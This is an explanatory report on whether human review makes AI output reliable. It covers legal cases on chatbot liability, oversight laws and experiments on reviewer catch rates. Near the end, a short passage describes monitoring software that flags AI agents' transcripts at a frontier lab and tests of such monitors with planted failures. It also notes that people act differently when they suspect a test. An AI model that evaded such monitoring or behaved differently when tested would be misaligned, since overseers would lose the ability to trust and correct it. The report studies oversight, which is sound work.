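New cases seem to be declining. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the improvement came more from the AI than from its reviewers. Part of the latest drop may disappear as he finds more decisions.

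The remaining errors may be harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which observed that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A quick search for the case's name would have caught most of the early errors, but it won't reveal these because the case exists, so the lawyer has to read the decision.

Consultancies with far larger staffs have had the same trouble. The Australian government agreed to pay Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalising welfare recipients, and the report contained invented references. It passed through both Deloitte and the government before Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the literature, noticed the false references after publication. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, and in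 a corrected version it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described hallucinations in a report by KPMG.

### False claims about who does the work

Some companies advertise human oversight that does little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe language that mentions a human in the loop to present an AI system in the best possible light, much as greenwashing does with environmental claims. The paper argues that a nominal reviewer can protect a flawed system from criticism, since the company can point to that person when asked about errors. Some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives companies another reason to add a person. IBM has warned that human-in-the-loop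 arrangements can amount to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web.

Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports it. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim of human oversight probable humanwashing. Their paper is conceptual and names no offending companies, so it doesn't show how common the practice is, but the question is still useful to ask a vendor. A reviewer who changes nothing in 10,000 cases may be working with an excellent AI, but the company should be able to show that by having someone else recheck a sample.

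Other companies have done the reverse and hidden people behind a product they sold as automatic. Nate, an American start-up, offered a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

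Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. In fact, the great majority of orders needed help from workers abroad. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the commission imposed no fine, partly because of the company's weak finances.

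Hidden workers may have made Presto's orders more accurate, so customers at the window had little to complain about. The harm was to investors, restaurant chains and anyone else who judged the technology by those orders. They would credit the software with work that people had done, and might expect the same accuracy at a price that assumed no staff. Humanwashing leads buyers to make the opposite mistake of crediting a human reviewer with reliability that comes from the AI or doesn't exist.

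### The catches that nobody counts

Failures of review become public much more easily than successes. A judge may write a public order about an invented case that a lawyer files, but there is no public record of one that a lawyer finds in her draft and deletes. After collecting more than 2,000 cases, Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered."

The database therefore can't show how often lawyers catch the AI's fabrications. If American lawyers had stopped another 587 filings containing them before submission, they would have caught 50%, and if they had stopped 58,000, they would have caught 99%, but nobody knows which is closer. The number of misses is also uncertain, because the database covers only cases in which a court discussed the AI's use, and judges and opponents don't look up every citation.

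Public records also distort the comparison with autonomous products. When a lawyer misses an AI error in a court filing, the record includes a signature, a date and often a published decision, while a chatbot that misinforms a customer may leave only a private transcript. Counting news reports could easily make supervised AI seem to make more mistakes. Vendors' success stories have the opposite bias. To calculate the share of AI errors that lawyers catch, researchers would need the AI's original drafts as well as the filed versions, and law firms have to keep those drafts confidential.

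## Who is liable when a human signs off, and when nobody does?

A company that uses AI can be liable for harm the AI causes whether or not a person approved the output. Human approval mainly changes who else the victim can sue and what the victim has to prove.

Suppose the patient who feels sick reads a reply saying that nausea is a common side effect and that she should keep taking her tablets. The reply doesn't mention that her kidneys clear the drug slowly, although her record shows this. The drug builds up in her blood and she ends up in hospital. A nurse may have approved the AI's draft, or the software may have sent it by itself. The table shows the claims she could usually bring in a common-law country such as the United States, Canada or England, though the details vary.

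| Defendant | If the nurse approved the reply | If nobody reviewed it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Professional negligence | No claim | A competent nurse could have missed the error |
| Clinic, as her employer | Liability for the nurse's negligence | No claim | The nurse was not negligent |
| Clinic, as user of the AI | Negligence in choosing the product or staffing the review | Negligence in letting the AI answer alone | It tested and monitored the product with reasonable care |
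| Developer | Negligence or a defective product | Negligence or a defective product | It warned the clinic about errors, or the clinic misused the product |

### When a nurse approved the reply

To win a claim for professional negligence, the patient must show that the nurse owed her a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonably competent nurse, and that this failure caused the injury. The duty is rarely in doubt. A nurse who approves the draft adopts it as her own advice. The High Court in London took this view of lawyers in June 2025, holding that those who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

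How much checking the standard of care requires is less clear. In Biro's experiment, between 65% and 75% of the physicians missed each planted error. A nurse who missed a similar error could argue that most competent colleagues would have missed it too. A court doesn't have to accept this argument, because a whole profession's usual practice can be careless. Still, signing a harmful message doesn't prove that the signer was at fault.

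The patient must also show that proper checking would probably have prevented her injury. Suppose a careful nurse with enough time would catch this error 40% of the time. Under the usual "more likely than not" test, the patient would lose. French courts can instead compensate a victim for the loss of a chance, so if her losses came to €100,000, she might receive about €40,000. A court would look at the particular draft instead of an average catch rate, but it would still be harder to blame the injury on poor review when the error was hard to spot.

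In practice the patient will probably sue the clinic, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work and the clinic is more likely than the nurse to be able to pay. The clinic may also have been negligent itself, for example if it told the nurse to verify every statement but gave her four minutes per message. A claim for that negligence could succeed even if she did everything she could in the time.

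A claim against the developer is harder. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* finds that victims of unsafe AI products have very few legal options against their makers. In the United States, the maker of a prescription drug can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary." A developer of medical software could similarly argue that it warned the clinic of possible errors and relied on a clinician to review each draft. If courts accept this argument, the developer's promise that a person checks the output also gives it a legal defence.

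### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and wrongly shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident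 would have been minor "except for human failures".

A nurse who reviews AI drafts would be in a similar position if her screen didn't show the patient's kidney results. She could read every word carefully and still approve the draft.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case fits Elish's idea only partly, because federal investigators found that the driver had been distracted by her phone, so she had some control and failed to use it. She took the criminal blame, but Uber handled the compensation claim, settling with members of the victim's family within two weeks. The same division seems likely for employed reviewers, who probably have more reason to worry about their job, licence or reputation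 than about paying damages.

Marnie Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, has proposed a test of whether the reviewer who signed off had a "material capacity to control" the process and used it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). This requires access to the relevant information, an understanding of how the system functions, a real possibility of contradicting it and the power to intervene. A nurse who couldn't see the kidney results would fail the test for lack of information. Staff who risk dismissal for departing from an algorithm's prediction, as STAT reported of NaviHealth, would fail because they have no real possibility of contradicting it.

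Under this test, a reviewer's lack of control would not automatically make the clinic or the developer liable. The patient would still have to prove causation, and the court would have to work out who controlled the conditions that mattered, perhaps the manager who set the schedule or the developer who designed the screen. This would be fairer to reviewers but slower and more expensive for victims. The test is also only a proposal, based on Spanish and French law, and courts don't have to follow it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the related argument that the law should consider how well different designs work before it assigns responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating" the person in the loop.

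When a named person reviews the AI's work, a victim still has a clear way to seek redress, as with an ordinary prescription renewal. Judges also have long experience of deciding whether a nurse was careless. But if software acted alone, the patient may have to show what went wrong inside a product whose maker holds most of the evidence. The importance of this difference depends on how courts treat unsupervised AI, and early decisions have been more favorable to claimants than many companies hoped.

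### When the software answered alone

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the correct rule, that the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

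The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

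Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the C$1,630.36 the tickets had cost and the C$979.48 reduced fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt had no lawyer, which suggests that compensation need not be hard to get when there was no human reviewer, as long as the loss is small and the customer has kept a screenshot.

The case leaves open whether a company would do better if it could show careful testing and a low error rate. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had given no information about what kind of system it was. It also relied on its contract terms without producing them. As a small-claims decision, the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

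In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot had falsely described both doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the texts behind it contained no such claim. The judges replied that the company had enough control over the chatbot, because it had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter after a consumer organisation complained. They also thought the company should have expected people to ask whether its doctors were specialists.

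DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the two decisions and suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their website chatbots tell customers. Strict liability means a company is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. That reading goes a little beyond the decisions, since both found the company could have done better. Neither case involved serious harm, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

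### Can a company tell users to check for themselves?

Many products without a human reviewer rely on the user to spot mistakes. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court refused to accept this as a defence (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam, the summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. The AI had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated businesses, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

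German courts had treated ordinary search engines as intermediaries, which become liable only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. The Munich judges decided that this protection didn't cover Google's AI summaries, because the AI evaluated its sources and combined them into new statements, and Google controlled the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that courts had spared search engines broad monitoring duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines. That reason doesn't apply to AI summaries, since people can find their way around the internet without them.

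Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges held that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally free anyone from liability for making it. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it. They also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The Hamm court had rejected a similar defence, reasoning that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

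The Munich judges were also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claims, so the publishers could not take action against them. The publishers had complained to Google in February, first by letter and email and then through its online form, but Google did not correct the summary in response.

The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. This was an interim injunction, so the publishers received no damages. Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its overviews were accurate (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The ruling was not yet final, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

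German courts do not all agree. Four days later, a Berlin regional court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers this approach and warns that direct liability could lead companies to suppress too much. The Berlin claims were different in kind, so the rulings may be partly compatible. The disagreement matters less for a clinic or an airline whose chatbot talks about the business's own services, because the business can't plausibly present itself as a neutral guide to other people's websites.

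DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision by June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

These cases mean that the clinic would struggle to blame its chatbot or to say that the patient in hospital should have checked. But they concern false statements about fares, qualifications and businesses, not physical injury. In an injury claim, she would usually still have to show that the clinic was careless, and the dispute would probably centre on its decision to send such messages without review. A clinic with good trial data could reply that a nurse would have missed the error too, or that its reviewers used to introduce more errors than they removed. No court seems to have tested either argument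 yet.

### Laws that depend on a person's involvement

Some laws require a human decision, and others apply only when there isn't one.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has said exactly how.

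The Act doesn't set a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. A commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Reviewers are blamed for ignoring the data if they overrule the AI before a tragedy, and for enforcing its bias if they follow a discriminatory AI. This is a serious objection to oversight by people without enough time or information, but a weaker one where reviewers can quickly check the AI's answer against a document.

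Breaking Article 14 would not automatically entitle a victim to compensation either. Silva Urdaneta thinks the Act may help courts decide how much care a company should have taken. Botero Arcila, in *AI liability in Europe*, argues that rules to reduce risk are rarely enough by themselves, and asks who should pay when an AI supervised by a human resources officer discriminates against someone.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. A bank could try to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm each of the software's refusals and then saying that the decision was no longer fully automated. European data protection authorities have said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision,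 but an outsider can rarely tell whether that person gave it any thought.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have owed her no explanation, and the bank, which hadn't calculated the score, couldn't have given one. The Munich judges were worried about a similar gap. For vendors, the judgment means that a product is still covered by Article 22 if the person who signs off at the customer's end nearly always follows its output.

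California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a human decision only when a health insurer wants to deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must then decide, after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still approve care automatically, so the law requires human review only where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment. But Cigna's doctors had also signed their denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, so it would improve such a process only if regulators checked whether the doctors really considered the patient's history.

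The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a human signature matter less. It covers products, including software and AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the developer remains liable to the victim for all of it, so a nurse's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owes the patient. Judges must also consider how people can be expected to use the product, so the patient could argue that the developer should have known nurses would skim.

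The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so Moffatt and the Munich publishers could not have used it. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or only false information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

### Contracts and insurance

Developers try to pass the risk to their customers. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, required users to check the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The terms also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and the previous 12 months' fees. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a clinic that accepts a low cap may have to compensate a patient in full and recover almost nothing from the vendor.

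The patient isn't bound by a contract between the clinic and its vendor. A company can ask its own customers to accept a disclaimer, but some countries limit what it can exclude. In Britain, for instance, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A cap like the one in Doctronic's terms would therefore protect a company better in some places than in others. It's also unclear how much a prominent warning would help. The Munich judges stressed that nothing in the summary suggested it might be unreliable, so the result could be different if Google adds a clear warning.

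Whether a successful claimant gets paid depends on insurance, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injury and defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. It excludes any actual or alleged use of AI. If a clinic used AI to write a message, that exclusion would apply whether or not a nurse approved it.

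Other insurers are starting to cover AI errors. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI products that perform worse than expected. The policy could pay for claims that resulted from a chatbot's accuracy falling from 95% to 85%, but it might not pay for a single wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95% accurate. Such a policy requires someone to measure the product's error rate before and after the sale, which many buyers never do. Doctronic also has a malpractice policy for its AI, but it is too early to know how insurers will handle disputed claims under these policies.

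### Does liability make products more reliable?

Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that liability is one of the main ways the public can demand accuracy. He would hold companies responsible for an AI agent's promises and mistakes, as they are for a human employee's. If companies were liable for a person's errors but not an AI's, they would have a reason to replace people even when the AI was worse.

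The three chatbot and search cases give this some support. Aesthetify switched off its chatbot immediately after the complaint and then changed it. Air Canada said it had noted the problem so it could update its chatbot. Google's later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But each company corrected one kind of answer after someone complained, which doesn't show that its product became more accurate overall. Aesthetify's filter suppressed the German word for a medical specialist, so it may also have blocked correct answers about staff who had that qualification.

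Whether human review saves more in liability than it costs depends on the size of the claims. If a chatbot handles a million conversations a year, gets 2% of them wrong, and one wrong answer in 100 leads to a successful claim, there will be 200 successful claims a year.

| | Average claim of C$812 | Average claim of C$50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of claims | C$162,400 | C$10 million |
| Cost of a careful review at C$3 per conversation | C$3 million | C$3 million |
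| Share of claims that review must prevent to pay for itself | Impossible | 30% |

If the average claim is as small as Moffatt's, no reviewer could save the company enough money to cover the cost of review, though a cheap improvement to the software might pay for itself. If the average claim is C$50,000, careful review is worthwhile if it prevents at least 30% of claims. A cheaper option is to have an employee who earns C$40 an hour spend ten seconds approving each answer, for a total cost of about C$111,000. This quick review might catch almost nothing, but it would still be worth the money to the company if it satisfied a regulator or moved the blame to someone else.

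Personal responsibility can make reviewers more careful. The three physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study checked everything because they felt accountable for the reports. But fear of a lawsuit can discourage reviewers from overruling the AI. The risk of a court sanction has not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations.

Ben Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that they relied on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. As with humanwashing, such rules benefit both the agency and the vendor, because the agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

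This criticism is strongest when the system is allowed only because a person reviews its decisions. If a benefits office would not let an algorithm cut payments by itself, but allows it because an official signs each decision, an ineffective official leaves people worse off than a ban would. The criticism is weaker when the system is already better than the people it assists, because a weak review adds little protection but may do little damage. Green's evidence also comes mostly from older predictive algorithms in government, where the people affected often can't go elsewhere.

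Green would make the institution responsible for proving that oversight works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them. The public could then examine that evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A private clinic doesn't answer to voters, but its regulator or insurer could make a similar demand. Before accepting a nurse's signature as a safeguard, either could ask the clinic to plant errors in a sample of drafts and report how many the nurse caught.

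## Which review designs add reliability?

If a clinic plants errors in its AI's drafts and finds that its nurse catches only a third of them, it could change when she sees the AI's answer, what the screen shows her or how it assigns responsibility. It could also have a second AI check the drafts. Several of these changes helped less than expected when researchers tested them.

### Who judges first

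Two studies found no clear benefit from asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer, although this should protect them from anchoring. In the heart-sound experiment, people who judged first did no better when the AI was wrong. Everett and colleagues found similar scores whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's answer.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two workflows for physicians using PULSE, an AI that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. PULSE got 57% of the diagnoses right by itself. In the serial workflow, physicians made a diagnosis, then saw PULSE's answer and could revise their own. In the concurrent workflow, they saw its answer together with the case.

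| | Serial, 5 junior specialists | Concurrent, 3 junior specialists | Concurrent, 3 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 48–56% | 45–60% | 49–62% |
| Correlation with PULSE's answers | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.39–0.75 |

Both workflows beat unaided physicians (35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents), and neither was clearly more accurate than the other. The physicians who formed their own view first ended up closer to the AI. The groups were tiny and contained different people with different experience, so the order may not be the cause. Still, the study does not support the idea that judging first keeps a reviewer independent.

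Another design keeps people's judgments independent of the AI by never showing them its answer. In the hybrid confirmation tree, described in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers used more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to calculate how accurate this design would have been. It would have been more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

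Independent reviewers did better because they accepted more of the AI's correct answers, even though they caught fewer of its errors. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, the second person overruled it only 47% of the time, whereas people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Accepting correct answers mattered more because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. A company that mainly fears the AI's rare mistakes might prefer to have people decide after seeing its advice.

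The design also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it suits only questions with a few possible answers, since two people's replies to a patient would not match word for word. Letting people outvote the AI also stops helping once the AI is accurate enough. If each person is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, two people who outvote the AI are more likely to be right than the AI only if its accuracy is below about 94%.

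These results conflict partly because the studies tested different things. When a reviewer judges first and then sees the AI's answer, only her first opinion is independent of the AI. The AI's error rate also differed between the studies. It was wrong on all of the last ten heart sounds but on fewer than a quarter of the cases that Berger and colleagues analysed, so a design that makes people agree with the AI more often would look harmful in the first study and helpful in the second. Recording the reviewer's first answer may still be worthwhile, because it lets a company see how often the AI changes her mind, and in which direction.

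### What the reviewer sees

AI agents usually show a log of their steps so that people can check their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft Research, used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

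In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable.

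For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half with the old interface and half with the new one.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
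| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows. Reviewers caught 54% of the errors with either interface, and the new one produced two more correct judgements because they rejected fewer good answers. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest improvement. But a vendor could truthfully advertise that its new screen makes reviewers faster and more confident, even if they miss just as many errors.

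Links to source passages seem more promising when the AI works from a fixed set of documents, such as a patient's record or a returns policy, than when it does open-ended research. They helped the law students reviewing default judgments, where the court file contained the facts the students needed. Links to screenshots helped less in the second Microsoft study, where a web agent may have visited the wrong site or overlooked a better one. A reviewer can use a link to check what the AI found, but the link doesn't show what the AI failed to look for.

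### Who is responsible

Companies often tell reviewers that they are responsible for whatever they approve, hoping to make them careful. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in a randomised trial with 96 physicians, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. After each diagnosis, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

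| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference to accuracy. Reminders at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, though that difference could be due to chance. Equal responsibility clearly made physicians' confidence a poorer match for their results.

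The reminders are easy to add and worth trying, but the trial doesn't show that responsibility explains their effect. A prompt to look again might have worked as well without mentioning blame. The physicians also weren't treating real patients and faced no real liability. The published results don't include GPT-5.2's own accuracy, so it is unclear whether the reminders helped physicians accept good advice or reject bad advice. Liu and Wu warn that the effect could fade as people get used to the prompts, and ten cases are too few to test this. A prompt triggered by disagreement can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake.

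### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can read every draft within seconds and doesn't get bored. Companies that sell AI-written clinical notes commonly use one to compare each note with the transcript of the visit. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the AI judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's setup. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

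This is a serious weakness, because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the three audits of AI-written notes that they cite. They explain that a judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the note to check. They therefore had the AI list the facts in the transcript first and then search the note for each one. The more sensitive of their two versions flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of complete notes. That is an improvement, but it still misses almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught missing warnings about as often as false details, so people may be most useful as a second check on what the AI left out.

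Using several AI reviewers catches more errors than using one, but can still miss some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

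Those seven show how much AI systems share blind spots. If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, at the rates he reports, there would have been less than a 2% chance that all 11 would miss the same error even once. Some of the 11 were versions of the same model, so some overlap was to be expected.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that caught 71 planted errors. A person would have to read all the others to find out whether each one identifies a real flaw in the original paper or is wrong.

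False alarms do more damage if the second AI can change the decision. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) let two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, replace another AI's choice among seven policies. Each model replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with wrong ones. Ali then accepted a change only if the reviewer showed, and a simple program confirmed, that the original choice broke a fixed rule and the new one didn't. This protected every correct choice, but it also blocked many useful changes in a second task, where the original choice broke no rule and yet wasn't the best available. Larger models would probably spoil fewer correct choices, but the restriction has little downside where breaking a rule is the main danger.

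A machine checker can reasonably replace a human one if it compares specific statements with a reliable record and the company has measured, on its own cases, what share of errors the checker catches and how often it raises false alarms. An ordinary program is even better when the rule is exact, such as a refund limit. The case for replacing the human is weaker when the likely mistake is an omission, or when the checker and the AI it checks rely on the same incomplete record.

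At very large volumes, machines have to do most of the checking. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that monitoring software at the AI company Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Their employer, Apollo Research, has tested such monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures. According to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flagged transcripts.

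### Keeping reviewers alert

To keep security staff alert, airports have long used software that projects a stored picture of a gun or bomb onto the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes screeners see threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get. American clinical laboratories must similarly process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

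In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched screens of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of trials. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in another, every planted target was a T, and students became no better at finding an O.

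A clinic that plants only wrong doses may therefore make its nurse better at spotting wrong doses but not missed emergencies. Finding a letter on a screen is also much simpler than reviewing a medical message, so the benefit may not carry over. Planted errors are still useful for measurement. With 100 of them, a clinic can estimate a catch rate of about 50% to within 10 points. It must also count the sound drafts the nurse changes, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The measured catch rate is probably an upper limit, since Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test.

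Few organisations seem to take such measurements. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in that field. Even the best-developed design it describes, in which analysts approve an agent's work at set checkpoints, did not include a test of whether they catch the agent's errors.

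A company needs random audits to measure how often its AI is wrong in real use, because planted errors can't show this. In these audits, someone thoroughly checks a random sample of cases, including ones that no reviewer saw. The auditor should decide each case before seeing the first reviewer's verdict, or the audit may repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

Limiting reviewers' workloads protects the time they need to check each case, but only if the remaining cases wait. If those cases go out automatically once the queue is full, the product becomes autonomous on its busiest days. Making them wait can create a long backlog after a sudden surge. Pistillo and colleagues note that at 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear.

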